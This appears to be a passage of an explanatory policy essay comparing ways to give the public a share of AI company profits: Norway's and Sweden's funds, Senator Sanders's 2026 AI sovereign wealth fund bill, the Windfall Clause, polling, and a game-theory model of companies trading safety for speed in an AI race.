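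Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, traces this proposal back to 2014 and argues that a 21% profits tax already makes the government something like a partner in every company. The government receives 21% of the profits and bears part of the losses, because companies can deducts losses from later taxes. Holding shares would make the partnership explicit. It would also make tax avoidance much harder, since a company that hid its profits from the government would have to hide them from its other shareholders too.

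However, the government would lose some control over when it got paid. A profits tax can still bring in money in a year when a company reinvests everything it earns, but non-voting shares bring in nothing until the company pays its shareholders or the government sells the shares.

### Norway's fund

Norway has the best-known public fund that invests for income. Its Government Pension Fund Global was worth more than $2 trillion in mid-2026, or over $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The money came from oil and gas, and a branch of the central bank invests it under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament.

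The fund owns about 1.5% of all the shares listed on the world's stock markets, spread across thousands of companies, as well as bonds and property. Its rules limit it to 10% of the votes in almost any company and bar it from investing in Norway, so politicians can't use it to run Norwegian businesses.

Norway's fund votes its shares. It has opposed some very large executive pay packages, including Elon Musk's at Tesla, and it refuses to invest in certain companies on ethical grounds. But its stake is too small to decide votes on its own, and it doesn't try to put its own people on boards or run companies.

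Since 2017 the government has planned to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, down from 4%. This is roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, so in theory the money will never run out. The government may spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The money goes into the national budget rather than to citizens as cheques, and it pays for around a fifth to a quarter of the budget's spending.

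Critics of Sanders say that Norway is a poor precedent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from natural resources the government already owned or controlled, and did not take half the stock of private companies. That difference is real, but Norway also collected much of its money by taxing private oil companies, whose profits now face a total rate of 78%. It introduced its special petroleum tax in 1975, after companies had started pumping oil. The left can reasonably cite Norway as a country that took most of the profits from a valuable industry without destroying it. But AI companies could move more easily than an oil field, so the same rate might drive them away.

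### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closer than any other rich democracy to using share levies to transfer control of companies. The plan arose because LO, the main trade union confederation, negotiated similar pay for similar work across the economy. This helped workers at weak companies, but it let the most profitable companies pay less than they could afford, and their shareholders kept the difference.

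Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, wanted workers to get that money back collectively. Under the plan LO adopted in 1976, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year and give them to union-controlled funds. The money would stay in the business. No individual worker would own any of these shares, and the funds would vote them.

The transfer would have been slow but would have had no upper limit. Suppose a company's yearly profit equals 10% of its market value. It would issue shares worth 2% of that value each year, so after *n* years the original owners would hold

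1 ÷ 1.02ⁿ

of the company. They would lose their majority after 35 years. At a company whose profit was 20% of its value, it would take only about 18. The most profitable companies would therefore have passed to the unions first.

The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in the election of September 1976 after more than four decades in government. The funds were one reason, although voters were also arguing about nuclear power. The party repeatedly weakened the plan over the next few years. When it returned to office and prepared a law to create the funds, tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Stockholm in October 1983. During the parliamentary debate, a photographer caught the party's finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds.

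The final law kept little of Meidner's idea. Companies paid cash through a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. The law limited each fund to 8% of a company's votes. When payments ended in 1990, the funds owned only a few percent of the market. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, and much of the money went to foundations for scientific research.

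The Swedish funds are the strongest evidence against the claim that public ownership is hard to undo. Few people saw any loss when the funds closed, because the funds had never paid them a dividend. Meidner's plan would also have taken decades to give workers control of most companies, which gave opponents time to organise. Norway's fund pays no dividend to individuals either, but all the main parties support it, and it doesn't threaten anyone's control of a Norwegian business.

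### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a share levy, based on the work of Bearer-Friend and Polcz, that takes half of each company in a single step and so avoids the slow Swedish transfer.

A company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own 50% of it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that the company would have to double its number of shares because it may not use existing stock. This would halve every existing owner's stake.

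The Treasury would receive half of every class of stock, whatever the company's rules say about issuing shares. Founders therefore couldn't keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Anthropic, for example, would have to issue the government a Class F share to match its founders', and the two holders would presumably split that class's 50.1% of the vote.

The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from at least one of four activities:

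- owning or running large AI data centres
- making chips, computers and networking equipment for AI
- developing, distributing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a scale that leading models had reached by about 2023
- researching or making advanced robots for commercial or industrial use

The Treasury would adjust the limit on calculations each year as training methods improved. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would probably not owe the levy, because it doesn't sell the model itself.

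Many of the companies that would owe shares also run other businesses, such as Google's search engine and Amazon's online shop. They would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and the public would then receive half of the AI company only. For comparison, the telephone company AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

The separation rules would bar an AI company from investing in any other kind of business, lending to one, sharing a director with one or forming a joint venture with one. No business outside AI could hold a stake in an AI company either. Read literally, the rules would force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

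A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats would be reserved, one each for a representative of labour, a representative of public safety or national security, and experts in managing large funds, in AI and in privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, could not own stock in the companies, and could not work for any of them for five years after leaving the commission.

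The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block decisions but would need another shareholder's support to pass them. Its directors would promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They could do so even if it reduced profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

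Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to people and on services such as health care, education and housing. It could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company. A company that underpaid the levy would have to hand over 60% of its stock instead of 50%, and one that moved its headquarters abroad but kept its management or most of its shareholders would generally still owe the levy. Companies that bought large amounts of AI equipment or services would report their suppliers to the tax authorities, so that the authorities could identify every large seller.

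The bill has made little progress. Sanders introduced it as S. 4825, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, reported that it had no cosponsors, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed a single sponsor in August. The committee does not appear to have taken it up by early December. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

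### Checking the $7 trillion and the $1,000

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of about 340 million people.

The size of the fund is less certain. Since the public would own half of each company, a $7 trillion fund would require companies together worth $14 trillion. In his People's Policy Project replies to the bill's critics (2026), Bruenig counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and a new company containing Google's Gemini models. Half of their combined value came to a little over $1 trillion, which would pay each person about $150 a year.

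Most of the difference must come from chipmakers, data centres and other AI businesses. The chipmaker Nvidia alone has been worth as much as $6 trillion. A large part of the money would therefore come from companies that make equipment, although Sanders presents the levy as a claim on companies that copied the public's work. The equipment makers' profits do depend on AI, but a levy on them needs a different justification, such as the public research behind computing or the need to share the gains from automation.

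A larger problem is how the fund would get $350 billion in cash. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expected it to come from company dividends, though he admitted that many AI companies don't make a profit. Dividends go to all shareholders, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive its half.

They are unlikely to earn that much soon. In a second article for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, Baker wrote that the US stock market was worth close to 40 times its yearly earnings. At that ratio, companies worth $14 trillion would earn $350 billion a year. If they paid all of it to shareholders, the fund would receive $175 billion, or $515 per person. AI developers that lose money would contribute nothing.

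The fund could sell shares instead. Roll Call reported that the bill forbids this, but the text only bars payouts that *require* a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that the fund could regularly sell some of its stock and still have plenty of influence. But to raise $350 billion a year, it would have to sell more than four times as much stock each year as Anthropic did in its record-breaking listing. Avi-Yonah warns that repeated sales would eventually leave the public with nothing to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after one decade and 18% after two.

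A 5% payout is also higher than Norway considers safe. If AI shares returned 3% a year after inflation, which is about what Norway expects from its investments, a fund that paid out 5% would shrink by 2% a year and lose half its real value in 34 years. AI shares might return far more, but their current prices already reflect expectations of very fast growth, so a company can grow quickly and still give its shareholders a poor return.

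Even the full $350 billion would be far too little to provide the "decent and dignified standard of living" that the bill promises. It is less than a tenth of what Americans spend on health care, and Congress could not spend the same money on both hospitals and cheques. Sanders describes the $1,000 as a starting point and expects the payments to grow as the companies do.

### The risk of owning half of one industry

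Norway's fund would lose little if any one of its companies failed. Sanders's fund would own half of each of a few dozen companies that all depend on AI, and many of them are one another's customers. Baker believes AI stocks are in a bubble. If they fell by half, so would the fund's value and the payments Congress could make from it. Alaska's dividend, which draws on a more varied set of investments, still fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

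Sanders replies that the public can't lose money because it would get the shares for free. His office says the companies would bear any losses. But all shareholders would bear them, including the public, which would own half the shares. Taxpayers would not have paid for the stock, but a family that relied on the payments, or a hospital whose budget depended on them, would still be worse off after a crash.

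A wealth fund concentrated in AI stock would act as insurance against losing work to AI, an advantage that a more varied fund lacks. AI companies are likely to be worth most if AI takes over a great deal of human work, which is also when people would most need the money. If AI proves disappointing, the payments will be small, but most people will still have their jobs. The fund would be poor insurance if competition kept AI companies' profits low while their products still replaced workers.

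The usual way to reduce the risk would be to sell some AI shares and buy other shares, but the public would then give up votes in the AI companies. Bruenig points out that Norway avoids this conflict by keeping two portfolios. Its wealth fund holds small stakes all over the world to earn money. Outside the fund, the state owns large stakes in companies it considers strategically important, including 67% of the energy company Equinor and 54% of the telecoms company Telenor. Bruenig says that by this standard, Sanders's proposal would turn AI developers into partly state-owned enterprises, and "wealth fund" is the wrong name for the result.

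### How the levy would affect investment

Hoover's article argues that AI, unlike oil, has value only if private companies keep inventing things, and that taking half their stock could reduce investment or send it abroad. A levy on existing shares can't discourage investment that has already happened, which is why Britain's 1997 tax on past gains looked efficient. But under the bill, whenever a company issued new shares after the levy, it would also have to give the fund an equal number for free.

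That rule would make selling stock a very expensive way to raise money. Suppose Tarn is worth $1 billion after the levy, with half owned by the fund and half by private owners. It wants to raise $100 million to build a data centre that will be worth exactly what it costs. New investors will pay $100 million only if they get shares worth $100 million, and the fund must receive the same number of shares for free.

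| Owner | Value of stake before | Value of stake after |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 million | $550 million |
| Earlier private owners | $500 million | $450 million |
| New investors | none | $100 million |
| Whole company | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |

The data centre covers its cost, but the earlier owners lose $50 million to the fund. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $200 million, twice what Tarn spent on it. Tarn would therefore turn down many worthwhile projects if it had to pay for them with new shares.

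Tarn could avoid this penalty by borrowing the money or using its own profits. The fund and the private owners would then share any gain equally, and Tarn would still want to build anything worth more than its cost. A mature chipmaker could do this easily. But AI developers that lose money have no profits to use, and heavy borrowing would make them more likely to go bankrupt. They also pay employees partly in stock, and each share issued to an employee would require issuing another to the fund.

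Congress could fix much of this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price. The public's stake would then shrink along with every other existing shareholder's as the company raised money, and would fall below half. Sanders would have to accept fewer votes for the public in return for more investment.

Start-ups would face the levy when they succeeded. In the earlier example of ten start-ups, the one that succeeded returned $1,080 million on a total investment of $1 billion. The fund would take half of that company and share none of the losses on the others, leaving investors with $540 million. Investors would finance such a group only if they expected the one success to be worth twice as much.

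Bearer-Friend and Polcz emphasise that shareholders would bear the cost of the levy, and that they can best afford it. The companies would also keep all their cash, unlike under a profits tax. Some supporters wouldn't mind if investment slowed. Sanders says the American people must be able to slow AI down, so slower investment, which Hoover counts as a drawback, may be part of the purpose.

Another objection is that the fund could weaken competition. If OpenAI cut its prices and took customers from Anthropic, OpenAI's ordinary shareholders might gain, but a fund that owned half of both companies would lose on one what it gained on the other, and customers would pay less overall. The fund would make more money if neither company cut its prices. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this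 when the commission's directors would have the same goals at every company. The commission would have some reason to favour price competition, because it would have a duty to promote fair competition and no need to maximise profits. But a fund that depended on dividends to pay every American would be under pressure to let prices rise.

### Staying below $200 million

A company with $200 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, and one with a dollar more would owe half its stock. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause's brackets to avoid such a jump.

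A company's incentive to stay small depends on how fast it could grow. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 20 times its July annualized revenue. At that ratio, a company with $200 million in revenue is worth $4 billion. If it crosses the threshold, its owners are left with $2 billion, and they don't get back to $4 billion until revenue reaches $400 million.

A fast-growing AI developer might double its revenue in less than a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. A robot maker that expects to grow by 5% a year would need about 14 years to double its revenue, so its owners would do better to turn customers away or sell part of the business. They couldn't split it into two companies under the same ownership, because the bill would add the companies' revenues together.

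The $200 million threshold is so low that the levy would also reach well beyond the companies Sanders usually talks about. Anthropic earns that much revenue about every day at its July rate. A threshold in the billions would still cover all the leading developers but exempt most younger competitors. A levy that rose gradually with revenue, from perhaps 1% to 50%, would also remove the sudden jump at the threshold, although it would have to raise the public's stake in a company several times as the company grew.

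### Critics on the left

Many people who share Sanders's aims oppose the fund because it would give the public a reason to want AI companies to grow. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan fears that Americans would start to think like investors. Shareholders benefit when companies raise their profits by replacing workers and weakening unions. Nolan notes that union pension trustees already face this conflict, because they must seek good returns from companies that may be fighting unions.

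Nolan also thinks the fund is unnecessary, because the federal government issues its own currency and can send people cheques whenever Congress votes to. He sees inflation as the real limit on how much it can spend. He accepts that taking stock from private shareholders would reduce inequality, but he would rather regulate AI companies strictly and tax them heavily, so that nobody's income depended on their share price. He concedes that people defend Social Security partly because they believe they have paid for it, and a dividend from a public fund might win the same loyalty.

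The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier make a related objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI stock would be tempted to weaken regulation and suppress competition. As an example, they say Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. They prefer taxes on data centres' energy use, combined with AI models that public institutions would build and run. A good public model could force private companies to improve theirs. Switzerland has already created a public model, Apertus, which performs less well than the leading commercial models but is much more transparent.

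Bruenig finds it odd that some critics expect the government to become a greedy shareholder while others expect it to run companies badly because it doesn't care about profit. He says the outcome depends on what officials want. Norway's Equinor makes large profits, while the US Postal Service provides a public service even when it loses money. The bill gives the commission many goals besides returns, but it would also make every citizen's payment depend on those returns, so voters might press for profits anyway.

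Baker mainly fears that a public stake would give President Trump and later presidents more power over AI companies. He doubts that legal protections for the commissioners would hold after a recent Supreme Court ruling on the president's control of federal agencies. He also argues that talking about an AI wealth fund helps the companies sell their stock, because it assumes that they will transform the economy. His own plan for non-voting shares in every corporation would avoid both the concentration in AI and the political control. But it would not give the public what Sanders wants most, a say in how AI is developed.

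Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, worries instead that the proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz gives the public too little control. He thinks the best reason for the government to take a stake in AI companies is to regulate them. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the shares might not produce much money, and voters would blame the government if a company it partly owned caused serious harm. Avi-Yonah would add a golden share, which lets the government overrule other owners on important decisions. If that proved too weak, he would consider regulating AI companies as public utilities, as American governments once did with railways, electricity suppliers and ice plants. Officials could then control prices and supervise the companies continuously without owning stock in them.

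## How much each scheme would collect, and whether it could be adopted

A public fund that owned half of every large AI company would have a far bigger claim on their profits than the Windfall Clause would create. But Congress would have to pass a law to set up that fund, probably against the companies' wishes, whereas a company's directors could sign the Clause now.

### The same profits under each scheme

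The table uses three example companies, with yearly profits of $100 billion, $261 billion and $2.4 trillion. The chipmaker Nvidia made $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026, and would make about $261 billion in a year at that pace. A profit of $2.4 trillion equals 2% of gross world product (GWP). The table ignores other taxes and assumes that the companies pay out everything they earn.

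| Scheme | Profits of $100 billion | Profits of $261 billion | Profits of $2.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, with the 2020 sample brackets | Nothing | $1.4 billion | $251 billion |
| 5% stake | $5 billion | $13 billion | $120 billion |
| 21% tax on all profits | $21 billion | $55 billion | $504 billion |
| Yearly 2.5% share levy, after ten years | $22 billion | $58 billion | $537 billion |
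| 50% stake | $50 billion | $131 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Nvidia would owe a little more than $1.4 billion under the Clause, because that amount is based on its after-tax profit and O'Keefe and colleagues count profits before income tax.

The Clause takes more than a 5% stake only when a company is extraordinarily profitable. If *p* is the company's profits as a percentage of GWP, the two schemes take the same amount when

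0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) = 0.05 × *p*,

which gives a *p* of about 1.27. That is $1.53 trillion a year, nearly six times what Nvidia makes now. To take more than a 21% tax, the Clause would need a company with profits of about 11% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any company passing 10%, since at a generous profit margin of 20% it would be collecting at least half of all the revenue in the world. The Clause never takes as much as a 50% stake.

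Altman's yearly levy of 2.5% would start small, but the public's share would grow each year. Once the full rate applied, that share would pass 5% in the third year. In the fifth year, the public's claim on the $2.4 trillion company would exceed what the Clause takes. It would take more than twenty more years for the public to own half of the company.

The Clause also collects much less if several companies share the profits. If ten companies each made $240 billion, instead of one making $2.4 trillion, each would owe $1.2 billion, and the Clause would raise $12 billion instead of $251 billion. A 5% stake in all ten would still carry a claim on $120 billion. The Clause collects less in this case because it is meant to deal with extreme concentration, but people who lost their jobs to AI would need just as much help if the profits went to ten companies.

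### Turning a stake into cash

A company must pay a tax or what it owes under the Windfall Clause even if its board objects, but a stake in the company brings in cash only through dividends or share sales.

The share of profits that a company pays out as dividends can reverse the order of the schemes in the table. If the company with $261 billion in profits paid out a tenth of them, a 5% stake would bring in $1.3 billion, slightly less than the Windfall Clause. At the $2.4 trillion company, even a 50% stake would bring in less cash than the Clause if the board paid out less than about 21% of profits.

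Shareholders can still benefit from profits that a company keeps. Suppose the company with $100 billion in profits is worth $2 trillion, and it reinvests everything so well that its value grows by $100 billion, or 5%. A fund with a 5% stake could then sell a twentieth of its shares for about $5 billion, and its remaining shares would be worth almost exactly what its whole stake was worth before. The fund would have as much money as if the company had paid out all its profits as a dividend, but it would own 4.75% of the company instead of 5%, and would have fewer votes if its shares carried any. If the company had wasted the money, there would be no growth to make up for the shares the fund sold.

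A company can also use its profits to buy back its own shares. A fund that sells in proportion to its stake gets its portion of the cash and keeps the same percentage of the company, while a fund that doesn't sell gets no cash but ends up owning a larger percentage.

The public can sell shares before the company has earned anything, which gives shares one clear advantage over profit taxes and the Windfall Clause.

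### What signing would cost

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a promising AI company would give up only $649 million by signing the Clause. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Under the sample brackets it would then owe $488.12 billion a year, and for simplicity they assumed that it would owe this forever. They reduced each payment by 10% for every year of waiting, because investors in internet software companies expected a return of about that size. The value in 2019 of all the payments, if the company were certain to owe them, is

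$488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $64.9 billion.

A 1% chance of owing that amount is worth $649 million. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, gives about $1.1 billion, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $446.7 million that year. O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of the Clause at $649 million, about 60% more after allowing for inflation. The comparison arguably makes the Clause look more expensive than it is, since Gilead's donation covered one year and the $649 million covers every payment the company might ever make.

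The estimate depends almost entirely on the windfall being unlikely and far away. Suppose that a company today has a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year from 2032. By the same method, the expected cost is

10% × $251 billion × 0.9⁶ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $133 billion,

or about 200 times as much. The yearly payment is only half as large as in the 2020 example and the chance of owing it is ten times as high. Most of the increase comes from starting the payments six years from now instead of 41, which alone multiplies the cost by 40.

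Nobody knows whether 10% is a reasonable figure, but it is consistent with at least one stock market valuation. A 10% chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year from 2032, discounted in the same way, is worth about $1.28 trillion, and Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. However, investors could have reached that price without expecting a windfall. A company that was certain to earn $130 billion a year forever would also be worth about $1.3 trillion, and it would owe just $100 million a year under the Clause. Signing therefore costs investors little if they expect large but ordinary profits, but about a tenth of the value of their shares if they are betting on a windfall.

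The higher figure undermines the legal argument for signing as well as the commercial one. Directors could defend spending $649 million on goodwill and political safety, but they would struggle to defend $133 billion, about twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in July.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies needn't fear looking boastful if they sign, because a company with better prospects would be less willing to sign, which makes a signature evidence against an imminent windfall. That signal would have been harmless in 2020, but today it might alarm investors who bought a company's shares because they expected enormous profits.

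Signing could still make sense as protection against a costlier law. At the $2.4 trillion company, the Clause would take about a tenth of the profits, while a 50% share levy would take a claim on half. Signing would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of such a levy by about 21 percentage points. A company that expects Congress to do nothing has no reason to sign for protection, so the Clause's prospects depend partly on how seriously companies take the threat of a law.

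### A race in which companies gain by signing

Companies might also sign because the Clause would make competition between them less dangerous. Bova, Müller and Harack tested this idea in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Their mathematical model is based on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to build AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly.

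Each company in the race has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins the whole prize. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Cutting safety therefore makes a company more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely if that company wins.

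How far companies cut safety depends on what the model calls enmity, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At 0 a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If all the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*, the leader chooses a safety level of

*g* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

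With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Under a Windfall Clause, the winner donates a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes. Companies would rather keep the money, and *d* measures how bad they consider giving it away, again on a scale where a disaster is 1. Because the losers like some of what the donations pay for, they mind losing less, and the Clause reduces enmity to

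*e* × (1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τ* × *d*).

Suppose *d* is 0.4 and the companies pledge 71% of the prize. Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which is no larger than the leader's lead, so the leader can be completely safe. If winning safely and keeping everything counts as 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 because the leader is now certain to receive the prize, even though it gives most of it away.

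Companies can also gain by signing before they know who will lead. In the example that Bova and colleagues treat as typical, two companies have enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. Without a Clause, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 23%. If both companies pledge the entire prize, the risk falls to zero, and both gain as long as they consider the donation less than about 42% as bad as a disaster. With five companies, the risk without a Clause rises to 45%, and companies gain from signing even if they consider the donation up to 67% as bad as a disaster.

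This is a real argument for signing, and it doesn't depend on public relations or on a windfall being unlikely. But it relies on assumptions that may not hold:

- One company wins everything, and nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.
- The Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This stops a company from staying out while its rivals pay, but it also lets any one company block the agreement. In late 2026 that would include Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.
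- The companies trust the winner to pay.

The pledges in the model are also far larger than those in the 2020 report, whose sample brackets would take about a tenth of a $2.4 trillion profit. In the same two-company race, with *d* at 0.4, a pledge of that size lowers the average disaster risk only from about 23% to 21.5%.

Bova and colleagues found that companies often have a stronger reason to sign once they know who is ahead, and concluded that early signatories would rarely want to withdraw. Their equations give some reason for doubt, because a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity would be completely safe without the Clause, so signing would only cost it money. In the two-company example, the leader is in that position 56% of the time. The Clause appeals most to companies in a close race and least to one that is far ahead.

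### Investors who prefer companies that haven't signed

The model leaves out investors, who supply the money for the race and might prefer companies outside the Clause, as O'Keefe and colleagues feared.

Part of the cost would fall on whoever owned the company when it signed. If signing reduced a company's value from $1.3 trillion to $1.17 trillion, in line with the estimate above, it would have to sell about 7% of itself instead of 6.3% to raise the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November. The new investors would pay less for their shares, so they could expect the same return as from a rival. The company would still raise the money, but its founders and early backers would be poorer.

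The Clause would do more damage to later investments. If a signatory already earning more than $1.2 trillion a year built a data centre that added $10 billion to its yearly profits, it would donate $2 billion of that and keep $8 billion, while a rival outside the Clause would keep the full $10 billion. To match the rival's return, the signatory would need a data centre that earned $12.5 billion for the same price. It would therefore turn down some projects that its rival would build, and might fall behind.

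O'Keefe and colleagues answered that windfall profits are so unlikely that they account for little of a company's present value. Neither this argument nor the claim that signing would cost a company little still holds if investors are buying AI shares mainly for the chance of a windfall.

Investors have accepted promises much less demanding than one to give away 20% of all profits above a threshold. Before Google went public in 2004, it promised to give about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year. In the 1960s and 1970s, members of an informal "5 percent club" of leading American companies gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity.

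If every competitor signed at once, as in the model, investors could not avoid the obligation by choosing a rival. But a start-up founded a year later could offer them shares free of the obligation unless it also signed.

### Public support for a compulsory levy

A law would bind such a start-up from the beginning, and many Americans seem willing to support one. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports that 69% of US adults supported making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. New taxes were almost as popular in the October poll that Ramzanali cited.

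The polling company Verasight ran and published the survey itself. It questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, just as Sanders introduced the bill, and weighted the answers to match the population. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 849 respondents read that "a Senator" had made the proposal and 841 read that Bernie Sanders had. Support was 69% in the first group and 64% in the second. Among Republicans, it was 59% and 48%. Each group has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the overall five-point difference could be due to chance.

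Much of the support was lukewarm. Among people who read the version without Sanders's name, only 21% strongly supported the levy, while 48% somewhat supported it. The question also had no "I don't know" option. On other questions in the same survey that had one, between 33% and 56% of people chose it. If a third of respondents had done so here, drawn in the same proportion from both sides, support would have been about 46%, which is short of a majority but still more than twice the 21% opposed.

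The question didn't mention any drawbacks either. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists the effect of wording among the reasons for caution, along with objections about property rights and lost investment. Schena (2026) stresses that creating such a fund would involve many hard choices, none of which respondents had to make. Support could fall once opponents began advertising against the bill, but it could also grow. Stanciuc links the idea's popularity to layoffs, noting that technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American job cuts in the first half of 2026 while spending more on AI.

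A voluntary promise might not earn AI companies much goodwill. In the survey, 43% of respondents thought the main purpose of the regulations AI companies have proposed was to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought it was to protect the public. People might judge a binding donation more kindly than a proposal for regulation, but a company that signed would start with little public trust.

### Lobbying and the new Congress

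The owners of AI companies have far more at stake in a share levy than any individual voter does. At OpenAI's March valuation, lowering the chance of a 50% levy by one percentage point would be worth about $4.3 billion to its shareholders. The levy would give each American perhaps $1,000 a year, even by the estimate of Sanders's office. In June, most of the industry was unenthusiastic about giving up 5% of its stock, and it would presumably fight much harder against giving up half.

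O'Keefe and colleagues thought a windfall would strengthen both the company's lobbying and the public's anger, and they couldn't say which side would win. They thought an early promise would avoid an expensive fight over money that already existed.

The November 2026 elections made Congress friendlier to a levy. Democrats won both chambers, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists seven Senate seats they took from Republicans, who had held a 53 to 47 majority. If Democrats lost none of their own seats, they and their independent allies, including Sanders, will have 54 in January.

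That is well short of what Sanders would need. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators if all 100 vote. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Congress can pass taxes and spending with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, but the rules exclude provisions that have little to do with money. The levy might qualify, but the commission and its power to appoint directors probably would not. A cash tax on AI companies would fit the procedure more easily, though Trump could veto that too.

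Sanders also lacks support among Democrats, none of whom had cosponsored the fund bill by the summer. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which will let him hold hearings. But the fund bill went to the Finance Committee, where he won't have that power. In a speech on 2 December he focused on another bill, which would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Commerce Committee has not acted on that bill since receiving it in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

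A smaller public stake might have a better chance, because Trump has supported the idea. He promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto", but added that he and the Democrats would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR. They will have to agree on yearly spending bills anyway, and could attach other measures to them.

Trump would probably need Congress for his own version too. The government already owns stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal mechanism for giving citizens part of the AI companies. Democrats can therefore refuse to authorise a 5% gift that they consider too small or too helpful to the companies, just as Trump can block a 50% levy. If the two sides can't compromise, supporters of a levy will have to wait for a new president in 2029, when the companies may have much more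 money to spend on stopping it.

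## Whether the obligation would hold once the profits arrive

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would owe very little until it was one of the richest organisations in history. It could then afford any lawyers to help it escape the obligation. Taxes and share levies have a similar weakness, because a rich company can challenge a law in court, move abroad or lobby for repeal.

### A search for loopholes worth trillions

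In 2020 Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a critique of the Clause that O'Keefe published two years later as *Jan Leike* (2022). Leike imagined a signatory with profits of $11 trillion a year. He argued that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape its obligation for just one year. The contract's drafters have to work now, on a tiny budget, because the windfall may never come. Even if they had $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one.

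Leike said he had made up these numbers, and the first is too high for the Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues sketched it. Under their sample brackets, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to escape the obligation. Even with that limit, it could spend about 200,000 times as much as the drafters.

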